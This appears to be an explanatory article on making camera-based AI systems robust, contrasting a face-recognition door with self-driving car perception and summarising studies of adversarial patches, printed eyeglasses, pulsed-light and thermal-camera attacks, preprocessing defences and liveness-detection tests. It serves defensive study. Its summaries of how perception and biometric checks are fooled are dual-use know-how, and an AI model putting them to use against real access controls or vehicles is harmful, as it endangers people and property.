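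Part of this gap exists because the best ordinary models also have better designs. Compared with ordinary models of the same or similar design, the robust models lose an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 classes. Bunzel compares the loss to an insurance premium. A loss of two points may be acceptable, but ten may make a model unusable.

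How much accuracy a system loses on ordinary inputs when it is made robust depends on the training method. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) tests two models that recognize a place from a photograph. Like the door in identification mode, they search stored pictures for the best match. Without special training, neither model had any robustness. With the new method, their first match was correct for 47.3% and 55.3% of attacked images, and their accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than 5 points. Plain adversarial training did better on attacked images only when it lowered accuracy on ordinary ones by 13 to 14 points.

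For the car, Wu and colleagues trained a detector on stop signs with adversarial patches. This cut the success rate of three kinds of patch from between 70% and 85% of images to between 15% and 19%. The detector's mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for how completely and correctly it finds objects, dropped slightly, from 0.562 to 0.539. But the training hardly helped against patches on people. The success rate of one kind fell from 68.5% to 67.6%, and that of another rose from 58.7% to 64.6%.

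This is a serious limitation on the road, where an attacker can choose among many kinds of objects. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) still lists protection against attacks not used in training as a core problem. Kilany and Mahfouz report the same problem in face recognition, where models trained against particular attacks remain vulnerable to others. But a company can limit what people can do in front of its camera, so it has a better chance of training against the attacks its system will face.

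### Guarantees and what they cover

Certification replaces the search for bad inputs with a proof that there are none within a certain distance. Suppose a network computes a single number f(x), where a positive value means "stop sign" and a negative one means "no stop sign". Its designers build it so that f changes by at most K for each unit of change in the input. K is known as a Lipschitz constant. To reverse the answer, an attacker has to push f(x) past zero, which requires a change of at least

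r = |f(x)| / K

If f(x) is 0.5 and K is 1, no change smaller than 0.5 can reverse the answer, whatever method the attacker uses. With several classes, the designers calculate this distance for the chosen class against each of the others and take the smallest. Computing the guarantee takes almost no extra time because, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) notes, it needs only one run of the network.

K is hard to keep small because the constants of successive layers multiply. Ten layers with a constant of 1.5 each give a bound of about 58, which reduces the guaranteed distance by the same factor. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds every layer with a constant of 1. This restricts what the network can learn, because its output must change slowly everywhere and still differ clearly between similar images of different things.

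The table compares Hu and colleagues' results with Bunzel's. Colour values are whole numbers from 0 to 255. Adversarial training usually limits the change to each value separately, while Hu and colleagues limit the total change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

| Model | Permitted change | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best ordinary model | None | 99.5% | Not applicable |
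| CIFAR-10, most robust adversarially trained model | 8 steps per value | 93.6% | 75.3%, measured |
| CIFAR-10, certified model | 36 steps in total | 92.7% | 81.7%, guaranteed |
| CIFAR-10, same certified model | 108 steps in total | 92.7% | 55.8%, guaranteed |
| ImageNet, best ordinary model | None | 91.0% | Not applicable |
| ImageNet, most robust adversarially trained model | 4 steps per value | 78.8% | 62.1%, measured |
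| ImageNet, certified model | 36 steps in total | 57.0% | 41.2%, guaranteed |

The certified model may look more robust on CIFAR-10 because it faces a much easier task. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and changing each by 8 steps gives a total change of 8 × √3,072, or about 443 steps. That is about twelve times the 36 steps for which the 81.7% holds. The two kinds of figures also mean different things. *LiST* (2026) explains that, for the same model and permitted changes, the guaranteed accuracy is a lower bound on the true accuracy under those changes, and the accuracy measured under attack is an upper bound.

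A sticker is far outside these guarantees, and so is a pair of printed glasses worn at the door. If the sticker covers 32 by 32 pixels and changes each of their 3,072 colour values by 100 steps, the total change is about 5,500 steps, roughly 150 times the certified 36. The guarantee covers faint changes to the image file, which are hard to make from outside the system, but not the large, local changes that people can easily make in front of a camera. So a developer should first work out what A(x) contains in the environment, then check whether the certificate covers it.

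### Declining to decide

A model needs less robustness if it doesn't have to answer every time. It can abstain when it is unsure, and the system then uses its fallback. If p is the probability that the answer is wrong, C the cost of a wrong answer and F the cost of the fallback, abstaining is worthwhile when

p × C > F

Suppose calling a guard costs a company $5 in working time and admitting a stranger costs it $50,000 on average. The door should then call the guard whenever the chance of a false match exceeds 1 in 10,000.

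A model's confidence is a poor guide to when it should abstain, as in the pizza box example, so developers add a detector of unfamiliar inputs. Such a detector might catch 99% of the errors in the earlier calculation and raise a false alarm on one ordinary input in 10,000. At the door, it would call the guard needlessly about once every five days. In the fleet, it would reduce the 36 daily errors to fewer than one, but it would also raise 36,000 false alarms a day, or 3.6 per car per hour. These alarms would come in clusters because successive frames are so similar. A developer could ignore alarms that last only one frame, but a car still can't brake hard every time the detector fires.

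Real detectors are much less reliable than this imaginary one, especially when unfamiliar objects resemble familiar ones. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026), a common method scores about 95 out of 100 on the easiest of five sets of unfamiliar images and about 73 on the hardest.

Attackers can also target the detector by searching for input changes that move its score across the threshold. A 2019 survey by Bagchi, Aggarwal and colleagues in *Grand Challenges in Resilience* reported that attackers could start from an unfamiliar image and alter it until the detector accepted it. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) cites evidence that attacks on familiar and unfamiliar inputs both make detection significantly worse. Strengthening the detector involves a familiar trade-off between accuracy under attack and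 accuracy otherwise. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) describes a method that adds noise to the detector's calculations, and more noise improves the first but reduces the second.

Other detectors look for evidence of an attack. Kilany and Mahfouz report that detectors for altered faces have worked only where the same small group of people appeared in both training and testing. A company door comes closer to this than most places, but employees join and leave, and the strangers it has to keep out are not in the training data. On the road, the on-demand defence by Wu and colleagues treats an object's sudden disappearance as a possible attack. The car must have detected the object at least once, so the defence would miss a road sign that the patch hides from the start.

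### When the fallback is safe

Letting a model abstain lowers the robustness it needs only if the fallback is safer than acting on a doubtful answer. At the door, it usually is, because an employee can safely wait several minutes for a guard to check their badge without relying on the model. Fires and medical emergencies are exceptions, so people must be able to open the door from the inside without the camera.

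The arrangement also has to withstand deliberate misuse. Someone who can trigger the fallback at will can keep employees out, which is an attack on availability. They can also trigger it so often that the guard stops checking carefully and waves people through, which leaves the entrance insecure even though the model is secure.

A car's fallback is less dependable. At 39 miles per hour, a car travels about 17 metres a second, and a driver who has been looking elsewhere needs time to take over. Stopping is safe on an empty side street but may not be in a motorway lane or on a railway crossing. To reach a safe place, the car has to keep detecting lanes, vehicles and pedestrians, perhaps in the same fog that triggered the fallback. The developer can therefore relax the requirements for normal driving, but the perception system still has to work well enough to bring the car to a stop.

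Yang and colleagues show how a system can use a guarantee to choose a fallback. Their system estimates from a camera image how well the tyres will grip the road. It adds random noise to the image many times and measures the spread of the estimates. For any change to the image up to a size ε, the median estimate is guaranteed to stay between the Φ(−ε/v) and Φ(ε/v) percentiles of that spread, where v is the standard deviation of the noise. These are roughly the 16th and 84th percentiles if ε equals v, and the 2nd and 98th if ε is twice v. The controller then steers in a way that is stable for every grip value in that interval.

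This works for attacks of any size, provided that the ordinary estimate is accurate to within a known margin. But a larger ε widens the interval and makes the car drive more cautiously, until it eventually stops. A stopped car still meets the guarantee, which covers only stability. Whether the car is safe depends on where it has stopped and what is coming up behind it.

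## What preprocessing does for a system and what it opens to attack

Developers rely on preprocessing as well as the model to make a system robust. They use preprocessing to reduce ordinary variation, reject unusable inputs, and remove changes an attacker has made. A step that does one of these jobs well may be useless for another.

If P is the preprocessing and m is the model, the output for an input x is m(P(x)). P reduces variation if it turns many versions of a scene, such as the same face in dim and bright light, into nearly the same picture. It protects against an attacker only if, for every altered input x′ that the attacker can produce from x, P(x′) is close enough to P(x) for the model to give the same answer. The attacker needs only one x′ for which this fails, and can exploit weaknesses in P as well as in the model.

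### From the camera to the face model

At the door, detection and alignment put every face at the same size and position. Lighting correction does something similar for brightness. A simple method takes each pixel value x, subtracts the average of the picture and divides by the standard deviation:

z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

Three pixels with the values 50, 100 and 150 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If a brighter lamp doubles the values to 100, 200 and 300, the result is the same. The method works less well when light falls on one side of the face, because the light then changes some parts of the picture more than others. It also can't recover detail from areas that are completely white or black. A company can avoid most of these problems by installing a better lamp.

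The system then checks the picture's quality. NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Quality*, an ongoing test of software that does this, covers algorithms that give each picture a single score and algorithms that report separate properties, such as focus, lighting, head pose and the effect of glasses. If the score is low, the system can take a new picture or switch to another method of identification. The separate properties let it tell the employee what to change.

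A quality check wastes time if it rejects good pictures and causes recognition errors later if it accepts bad ones. To measure how well quality-scoring algorithms predict these errors, NIST sets the recognition threshold so that 1% of genuine comparisons fail, then discards the 1% of pictures with the lowest quality scores. A perfect check would remove all the failures, but some remain because the algorithms don't always give low scores to the pictures that fail. They are better at finding the very worst pictures than the worst 5%.

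Even an imperfect quality check can be worthwhile at a door. In the earlier example, employees made 2,000 attempts a day and 60 failed. Suppose the check sends back 80 pictures a day, including 30 that would have failed. The other 50 pictures were good, and retaking them takes two and a half minutes in total at three seconds each. The quality scores also help detect drift, since a slow fall in the daily average may mean the lens is getting dirty.

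However, the check offers little security. A sharp, evenly lit photograph of an employee may well pass it, so detecting photographs and masks requires separate software. Repeated attempts also give a stranger a better chance of being accepted. If each attempt had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a false match, three attempts would raise the chance to about 3 in 10,000. The real increase is probably smaller, because pictures of the same stranger produce similar embeddings, but the company should still limit the number of attempts.

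### From the cameras to the car's model

A car's camera has to cope with large differences in brightness. Exposure control measures the brightness of recent frames and adjusts how long the sensor collects light for the next ones. This isn't enough at the end of a tunnel, where a long exposure turns the road outside white and a short one leaves the tunnel walls black. Many cameras therefore take several exposures in quick succession and merge them, a technique called temporal high dynamic range (HDR) imaging.

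*Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr and colleagues, 2026) gives typical exposure times of 0.8, 6.25 and 50 milliseconds for one kind of sensor. At 39 miles per hour, a car travels 1.4 centimetres during the shortest exposure and 87 centimetres during the longest. The merging software combines these slightly different views and assumes the light stayed roughly constant while the camera took them.

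An image signal processor then prepares the merged picture. It typically reconstructs full colour from sensor elements that each measure only one colour, reduces noise, and shrinks or crops the picture (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024, *SoK: Security of the Image Processing Pipeline in Autonomous Vehicles*). Lens correction uses measurements of the lens to straighten lines that a wide-angle lens has bent. Similarly, combining camera and lidar data requires knowing the exact positions of the two sensors. A knock to the camera can therefore cause errors even if every picture looks sharp.

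Tracking links detections in successive frames, so one bad frame needn't make the system lose a pedestrian. Some cars also store the signs they have passed (see the discussion of road driving). The car's mechanics provide some protection too. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) examines OpenPilot, an open-source driver assistance system that keeps a car in its lane. In the study's setup, the steering could turn by at most 1.25 degrees between two camera frames, so an error in a single frame could move the car sideways by no more than 0.3 millimetres at 45 miles per hour. An attacker therefore has to cause errors in many frames in a row, but an altered object can do that if it stays in view.

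### Why a car can't ask for another picture

The door's quality check depends on retaking pictures that fail, and a moving car has no time for that. At 20 frames a second and 39 miles per hour, the car travels 87 centimetres for every frame the system discards. If fog makes every picture fail the check for ten seconds, the car travels 174 metres without using its camera, just when pedestrians are hardest to see.

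Drones have a similar problem with thermal cameras, which measure heat instead of visible light. These cameras need periodic recalibration, during which they supply no usable picture. Unlike glare, recalibration can be postponed. The drone in *Real-Time Thermal-Inertial Odometry on Embedded Hardware for High-Speed GPS-Denied Flight* (2026) recalibrates immediately on request if it is flying slower than 5 metres a second and hardly turning.

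A more suitable check for a car rejects only the bad part of the input. Domeke and colleagues tested software that compares the brightness of three exposures with expected values, drops one that is far from its expected value, and merges the other two. They added false light to the longest exposure in 756 simulated night scenes. The software found the corrupted exposure every time and never rejected a clean one. The median brightness error in the merged picture fell from 60.5% to 12.6%.

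This is promising, but the test covered only one kind of corruption. Harmless changes in lighting can also make exposures inconsistent, and dropping an exposure loses detail. The unoptimized software added 109 milliseconds per picture, which alone exceeds the representative limit of 100 milliseconds that Wu and colleagues cite for cars.

The car can also give a damaged camera picture less weight and rely more on radar and lidar. This helps with obstacles, but neither sensor can detect whether a traffic light is red. The system also has to detect that the picture is damaged. Domeke and colleagues point out that it may keep using a corrupted camera stream that still has the correct format and triggers no fault warning.

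### Filtering out an attacker's changes

Many defences try to clean the picture before the model receives it. JPEG compression discards fine detail, median blurring replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, and bit-depth reduction rounds the colour values. Randomization resizes the picture, pads it or adds noise, with different random settings each time. Purification reconstructs the picture with a generative model, such as a diffusion model trained to turn noise into realistic pictures, to remove the attacker's pattern.

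Bit-depth reduction can remove an attacker's changes, but it can also amplify them. A filter that reduces 256 brightness levels to 16 puts the values 112 to 127 in one level and 128 to 143 in the next. Changing a pixel from 120 to 124 has no effect, because both values are in the same level. But a change from 126 to 130 crosses the boundary between levels, and the filter turns a difference of 4 into a difference of 16. An attacker who knows about the filter can concentrate on pixels near a boundary.

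Median blurring removes isolated specks but can leave a sticker in place. If one pixel in a block of nine is white and the other eight are grey, the median is grey and the white speck disappears. If a sticker covers five of the nine pixels, the median comes from the sticker. Purification may also preserve a sticker, since stickers are common on road signs. In face recognition at a door, purification might also alter the small details that distinguish two faces.

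Early tests made such filters look more effective than they were. Many attacks calculate how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the output. When a filter rounds pixel values, a tiny change usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the calculation returns zero and the attack fails, even though harmful inputs still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) found that seven of nine recent defences relied on hiding useful information from the attacker's calculation in similar ways.

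Adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account, defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly. When a step in a defence blocked the calculation of how to change the pixels, the attackers used a smooth approximation of that step in the calculation. When a defence was random, they averaged over many random draws.

Preprocessing still gave only modest protection in more recent tests, even against attackers who don't adapt to it. *REDPHYS* (Lou, Zheng and Zhao, 2026) tested three preprocessing defences on nine models that answer questions about pictures of physical scenes, including driving. Under one attack, which adds faint noise to the picture, 48.1% of answers were wrong. A filter that cleans the picture's frequency components reduced this to 42.4%. Across the 13 models in the wider study, 32.9% of answers were wrong without any attack. The attack therefore added roughly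 15 percentage points of errors, of which the filter removed about 6.

The largest improvement came from a defence that also cleans the text of the question. It reduced the success rate of malicious instructions in that text from 65.6% to 43.9%. This is little help to a door or a conventional car perception system, neither of which receives a written question. When the attacker put misleading text in an additional picture instead, the same defence raised the success rate from 49.1% to 50.8%.

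Lou and colleagues conclude that none of the three defences works against all types of attack. They generated each attack once, without adapting it to the defence, so a determined attacker would probably do better. They also tested a filter that removes adversarial patches, the defence most relevant to stickers on a road. But their only attack restricted to local patches produced an average error rate of 33.0%, almost the same as with no attack. The study therefore provides little evidence of how well the filter would stop an effective patch.

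A filter can also harm a system that is not under attack. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered the part of each video frame that showed the car ahead and measured the error in OpenPilot's estimate of the distance to that car. The table gives average errors in metres for random noise and for a simple computed attack. A minus sign marks an error in the opposite direction.

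| Filter | Random noise, car within 20 m | Random noise, car at 60–80 m | Computed attack, car within 20 m | Computed attack, car at 60–80 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.1 | 18.3 | 4.7 |
| Median blurring | 0.0 | −1.9 | 17.6 | 1.0 |
| Bit-depth reduction | 1.7 | −2.6 | 19.5 | −0.9 |
| Randomization | 4.5 | −24.2 | 4.6 | −22.0 |

Randomization removed most of the computed attack's effect at short range. But with random noise, which hardly affected the unfiltered system, randomization caused an average error of 24 metres for distant cars. Few carmakers would accept that error on every journey as protection against a rare attack. Median blurring did little against the computed attack at short range, but in a separate test it raised the detection score for stop signs in random noise from 70.5 to 94.6 out of 100. Blurring is mainly useful for reducing natural variation.

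Sato and colleagues found an even clearer conflict in their study of lane keeping. They designed a road patch that looks like dirt and inserted it digitally into recordings of 80 driving situations. The patch made the car leave its lane in at least 97.5% of the situations, on average in about 0.9 seconds, while a driver typically needs 2.5 seconds to react. They then tried JPEG compression, bit-depth reduction, added noise, median blurring and reconstruction by a neural network as defenses. Each weakened the attack at some setting. But at settings that still let the car drive correctly in every case without an attack, the patch succeeded 99% to 100% of the time.

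They suggest that these filters mainly disrupt changes too faint for people to see, whereas the patch is large and visible. This agrees with the calculation for median blurring.

### When a steadier picture steadies the attack

Reducing variation can even help an attacker. The lighting correction described above gives the same result for pixel values of 50, 100 and 150 as for values twice as high. If the three pixels belong to an attacker's printed pattern, the correction preserves the pattern's contrast, so the attacker has less need to account for the weather or the time of day.

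Sato and colleagues saw signs of this when they printed their patch and placed it on a one-twelfth-scale model road. They used OpenPilot's own camera and tested 12 lighting levels from 15 to 1,210 lux, roughly the range from sunrise to midday on an overcast day. At every level, the system computed a steering angle between 20 and 25 degrees to the left, compared with 0.9 degrees to the right without the patch.

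The camera images looked similar at all but the two darkest light levels. Sato and colleagues suggest that automatic exposure might be the reason and that it makes the attack more robust. This is plausible, but they didn't repeat the experiment with automatic exposure switched off. Automatic exposure is probably not the only explanation, since the patch still produced an angle of about 20 degrees at the two darkest levels, where the images looked different. The test didn't include direct sunlight, which can exceed 100,000 lux.

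Alignment could have a similar effect at the door. If an attacker wears printed glasses, alignment moves the glasses to the standard position along with the eyes, so the pattern has to work at only one size and angle. The fixed lamp and the mark on the floor also make the attacker's task more predictable. A company should keep these steps, because they prevent many ordinary errors, but it should test attacks through the complete system, starting in front of the camera. If testers add a pattern to the finished picture instead, they skip the steps that would weaken or preserve it.

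### Attacks on the processing itself

Some attacks target a processing step, so the attacker needs no knowledge of the model behind it. Domeke and colleagues aimed pulsed light at cameras that merge exposures. Merging assumes constant lighting, but the pulses add more light to some exposures than to others. On a Wyze security camera, steady light raised the picture's median brightness from 11.2 to 68.2, on a scale where 255 is white. Pulsed light darkened the picture instead, lowering the median to 9.0. In all ten trials, the camera also turned on its own spotlight or infrared mode, as it would in poor visibility.

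Compared with steady light, the pulses caused extreme darkening in 50% of frames on an iPhone 16 Pro, but they mainly brightened the picture on several other cameras. A camera that did not merge exposures also produced many darkened frames, though few were extremely dark. Some of the disturbance therefore comes from pulsed light in general and not from the merging step.

Domeke and colleagues also tested OpenPilot in a parked car, with the light three metres in front of the camera. The pulsed light severely darkened the area around a traffic cone in 23% of frames. The display normally showed a green path when the road was clear and a red one when something blocked it, but during the attack it showed neither. The test didn't establish whether the car would have failed to detect the cone or would have hit it.

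The attack is much weaker in a well-lit place. In simulated daylight, brightness changed by less than about 8% even at the closest range. On the iPhone, the median change fell from 60 brightness units in darkness to about 6 at 27 lux, which is far below normal office lighting. A company can therefore protect its door considerably by leaving the lights on, but a carmaker can't light every road at night.

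Merging exposures can still be useful. Kühr and colleagues showed in 2024 that it can reduce the effect of blinding a camera with strong light. It widens the range of brightness the camera can handle, but introduces an assumption about timing that a different attack can exploit.

Thermal cameras depend even more on processing. Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues, in *The Heat is On*, presented at a security conference in February 2026, found weaknesses in three parts of these cameras: the adjustment of contrast, the calibration and the lens. The contrast step normally enhances small temperature differences, but in scenes with widely varying temperatures it can fall back on a simple linear scaling:

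I_eq = α × (I − I_min) / (I_max − I_min) × 255

Here, I is the original value of a pixel, I_min and I_max are the lowest and highest values in the picture, and α is a constant, about 0.83 for one camera. A pedestrian with a value of 80 in a picture that ranges from 0 to 100 would get a brightness of 169. If a hot object raises the maximum to 1,000, the pedestrian's brightness falls to 17, although the pedestrian is as warm as before. The hot object can be anywhere in the picture, because the formula uses the maximum of the whole picture.

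Simulated heat sources reduced three models' pedestrian detection scores from between 0.30 and 0.73 to below 0.1. Bhupathiraju and colleagues report that the highest failure rate for detecting real pedestrians was 100% in driving tests at up to 40 km/h. Their highest success rate for creating false obstacles was 91%. Their countermeasure for the contrast problem reduced the loss in detection performance from 50% to 4%.

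The calibration weakness comes from the deployment environment. Fixed surveillance cameras often calibrate with a shutter, but this works poorly in changing scenes. Cameras in cars therefore commonly estimate the correction from the scene, which avoids interruptions. A hot object in view during calibration distorts the correction and leaves a false shape in the picture after the object has gone. The shape stays until the next calibration, usually a few minutes later. Sunlight and other natural heat sources can trigger the same weakness, so fixing it also makes the cameras more reliable when no one is attacking them.

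A system that combines sensors can still be vulnerable to an attack on just one of them. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026), a survey of attacks that use heat, warns about systems that rely on the thermal camera whenever visibility is too poor for the ordinary camera. In the dark, an attacker can then determine the combined result by fooling only the thermal camera. The fusion software therefore needs evidence that the thermal image is sound, even when the ordinary image is poor.

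Shrinking a picture can create a weakness. Kühr and colleagues describe attacks that hide information in a picture so that it becomes visible only after software has shrunk the picture. Suppose the software shrinks a face picture from 1,792 by 1,792 pixels to 112 by 112. The simplest method keeps one pixel from each block of 16 by 16 and ignores the other 255. An attacker who controls only the kept pixels, 0.4% of the total, controls the whole picture that the model receives. A person looking at the original might see only a little noise. If the software instead averages all 256 pixels in each block, each pixel has very little influence.

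Kühr and colleagues rate these attacks as a medium risk for cars. Two of the three they list require the attacker to get a manipulated image file into the system, and the third works through the camera but only from less than a metre away. They also found less security research on image signal processors than on other parts of the pipeline, so the small number of known attacks is not strong evidence of safety. A resizing attack through the live camera at the company door would be difficult for similar reasons. But if the company lets employees upload their own enrolment photographs, it accepts image files from outside, and controlling the camera and lamp does not protect it against manipulated files.

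## Access control: a controlled scene and a motivated attacker

### What a good picture is worth

A company that controls the camera, the lighting and where people stand gets pictures that face recognition software handles well. NIST's ongoing test of one-to-one verification indicates how much this helps, because it includes pictures taken with very different amounts of care. The table shows false non-match rates, or how often the software fails to match two pictures of the same person. The figures come from *FRTE 1:1 Verification*, a summary of NIST's results by Neurotechnology, one of the participating companies. They are as of 19 October 2026, except for the last row, which is from March 2023.

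| Pictures compared | False match rate | Best developer | Median developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two police mugshots | 0.001% | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Two mugshots at least 12 years apart | 0.001% | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Visa portrait and border-lane webcam picture | 0.0001% | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| The same, with heads turned at least 45° apart | 0.0001% | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Two border-lane pictures | 0.0001% | 0.28% | 4.70% |
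| Border-lane picture and unattended kiosk picture | 0.001% | 3.34% | 13.17% |
| Two unconstrained press photographs (2023) | 0.001% | 2.93% | Not given |

The false match rates in the table, one in 100,000 and one in a million, are stricter than the one in 10,000 that NIST requires for logging in to digital services. Good pictures make such strict settings practical. At the door with 500 employees and no badges, a rate of one in 100,000 would let in about one stranger in 200, compared with one in 20 at the NIST limit. With pictures as good as mugshots, the median algorithm would still refuse an employee only about once in 230 attempts.

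With kiosk pictures, the same setting would refuse employees often enough to be a nuisance. At 2,000 attempts a day, the median algorithm would refuse about 263 employees if the pictures were like those from the kiosk, compared with about 9 if they were like mugshots. The best algorithm would refuse 67 instead of 4. The people at the kiosk cooperated, but nobody supervised the camera. In many of the pictures the person's head tilts downward, some faces are partly outside the frame, and other people appear in the background.

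Error rates can be higher with a fixed camera than with no control at all. In March 2023, at the same false match rate, the best error rate was 3.94% on kiosk pictures and 2.93% on press photographs of people who made no effort to face the camera. The collections differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that kiosks are harder in general. But a company should look at the pictures its camera takes before relying on a controlled setting.

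Controlling the scene also matters more with an average product than with the best one. When the heads in the visa and border pictures were turned 45° apart, the best developer's error rate rose from 0.14% to 0.24%, while the median rose fivefold. Ageing makes less difference. A gap of 12 years or more between mugshots raised the median only to 0.61%, so a company needn't replace its enrolment photographs every year.

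The range of test pictures grew across NIST's older reports. In 2018, NIST searched a mugshot collection with other mugshots, poor webcam pictures and frames from surveillance video. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) attributed its low error rates to mostly excellent portraits of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. NIST (2021) added pictures from airport immigration lanes and kiosks for registered travellers.

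### What the intruder chooses

In all these tests, people showed the camera their own faces, but an intruder can show it something else. A successful attempt opens the door at once, and a failed one may have no consequences if nobody is watching.

The intruder also chooses whom to impersonate. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested systems that match selfies to identity documents, and Biometric Update's trade-press article *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports the results. Most systems rejected random impostors more than 99.99% of the time, but impostors from the same demographic group as their target succeeded ten times as often. A door that admits one in 10,000 random strangers might therefore admit one in 1,000 intruders who stole a badge from someone in their own demographic group. NIST's current figures partly account for this effect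 because they exclude comparisons between men and women.

*Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula et al., 2016) describes the best-known attempt to fool a face recognition model with something worn on the face. The researchers computed colour patterns for eyeglass frames, printed them and wore them in front of a camera. This was a white-box attack, meaning that they knew the model's parameters. The model misidentified nearly every picture for some pairs of wearer and target, but fewer than one in five for others. The wearers stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without outside windows, much like employees at a company door. These controlled conditions help the software recognise faces, but they also helped the attack.

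The 2016 models chose among at most 143 known people, whereas most current systems compare embeddings. In *AdvHat* (2019), Komkov and Petiushko attacked a widely used model of this second kind with a printed sticker on a hat, which made the model find the wearer less similar to their own stored picture. This is obfuscation, but an attacker who wants to open a door needs impersonation, which they did not demonstrate.

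Most intruders can do something simpler and show the camera an authorized person's face with a printed photograph, a video on a phone or a good mask. This requires no knowledge of the model.

### Detecting a false face

Presentation attack detection, or liveness detection, judges whether the camera sees a live person or an imitation. Testers measure two kinds of error:

attacks accepted = attacks that the software takes for live people / all attacks

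genuine users rejected = live people whom the software takes for attacks / all attempts by live people

The first rate is called APCER and the second BPCER. Averaging APCER over many kinds of attack can be misleading. If testers make 100 attacks with each of ten objects, and one mask always succeeds while the other nine objects never do, the average is 10%. But an intruder with that mask gets in every time, provided the mask also matches an employee's face.

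Passive detection examines a picture or short video without requiring the user to do anything. Active detection takes place during the capture and may require the user to blink or turn their head. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, tested 82 passive prototypes from 45 developers for NIST. The developers had not seen the stored pictures and videos used in the tests, but public sources described every type of attack in them. The tests also covered obfuscation (called "evasion" in the report), which matters to a casino looking for banned gamblers.

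Several developers' algorithms detected printed photographs, replayed videos and flexible silicone masks well, but every algorithm had high error rates on other kinds of attack. Ngan and colleagues did not test depth cameras, infrared light or requests for the person to move, so their results show the limits of software that has only an ordinary picture. A company that chooses its own hardware can detect these attacks more reliably.

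### The Homeland Security tests

DHS has since run two larger tests of commercial products. The first, the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration, covered six active and 15 passive systems. According to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*, the vendors chose phones for 661 volunteers to use, and DHS set a limit of 3% for each error rate. Testers also carried out more than 1,200 attacks.

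Two active and two passive systems stopped every attack. For attacks with screens and printouts, the median error rate was 2%, but one system's was 88%. None of the active systems met the limit on rejecting genuine users. Their rejection rates ranged from 3.5% to 58.6%, and the average was 9% for people aged 18 to 45 but 20% for older people. Nine of the 15 passive systems met the limit, but they were tested on stored pictures, so their results don't reflect the difficulty of taking a good picture.

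The second test, the Remote Identity Validation Rally, took place in 2025, and vendors began publishing their results in March 2026. According to Paravision (2026), one of the vendors, the test involved 645 volunteers, three phone models and three classes of attack. Class A covers printouts and screens, class B covers masks and cutout photographs, and class C covers costlier methods and special hardware. DHS set a minimum threshold and a stricter goal for each measure. The threshold for rejected genuine users was 5%.

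Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that eight of the 12 passive systems met this threshold, but only one met the threshold for accepted attacks. Of the six active systems, two met the first threshold and three met the one for accepted attacks. Only one passive system and one active system met every threshold. The table shows those two and the only system that stopped all attacks.

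| System | Test | Genuine users rejected | Attacks accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision | Passive | About 0.5% | 1.7% |
| Idemia Public Security | Active | 4.8% | 3.3% |
| Identy.io | Active | About 6% | 0% |

Paravision also says its system is about ten times faster than Idemia's, but its figure of 2.3 seconds is only the time the software needs to process a picture, while Idemia's 23 seconds includes taking the picture.

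Identy.io's 6% is for iPhones. *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026), the company's announcement, gives 3.4% for Android phones. The zero attack acceptance rate also calls for some caution. By the 3/n rule, a system that stops 300 out of 300 independent attacks could still accept up to 1% of similar ones, and the rule doesn't cover new kinds of attack.

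The three classes rank attacks by the effort they require, which is a poor guide to what a particular product will miss. A passive system from Aware stopped every class C attack but still accepted more attacks than the threshold allowed, according to Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track*. The attacks that got through must have been simpler, so a company can't assume that a product that detects expensive masks will also detect a photograph.

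### How poor light weakens security

These tests mainly show bad pictures inconveniencing genuine users, but a bad picture can also make a system less secure. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) studied nine commercial passive systems with 634 volunteers and three phones. The vendors had set their systems to reject 1% of genuine users, and the researchers counted a system as adequate if it rejected fewer than 3% on every phone.

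Seven of the nine systems were adequate with office lighting and a staff member guiding each volunteer. Four were adequate when an app took the picture automatically, and only one was adequate in low light (no more than 20 lux). In low light, the worst system rejected 66% of genuine users on an iPhone and 4% on a Samsung phone, but it rejected none on any phone in office light.

Howard and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the results:

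log(p / (1 − p)) = −4.27 + b

Here p is the chance that a typical system rejects a genuine user, and b is 0 for office light, 0.70 for automatic capture and 1.40 for low light. Since e^1.40 is about 4, low light quadruples the odds of a rejection. The chance of rejection rises from 1.4% in office light to 2.8% with automatic capture and 5.4% in low light. The automatic pictures also had warmer and more frontal light than the guided ones, so the absence of a staff member may not explain the whole difference in rejections.

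The researchers made no attacks, so the study doesn't show directly that poor light lets more of them through. They argue that nearly all users are genuine and that those the system rejects will complain, while attacks that succeed unnoticed draw no complaints. An operator under this pressure may loosen the threshold, which makes the system worse at detecting attacks even in good light.

This makes the lamp at the company door a security measure, even though it can't distinguish a photograph from a face. It keeps the number of rejected employees low, so the company can use a strict threshold.

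### Three tries and ten tries

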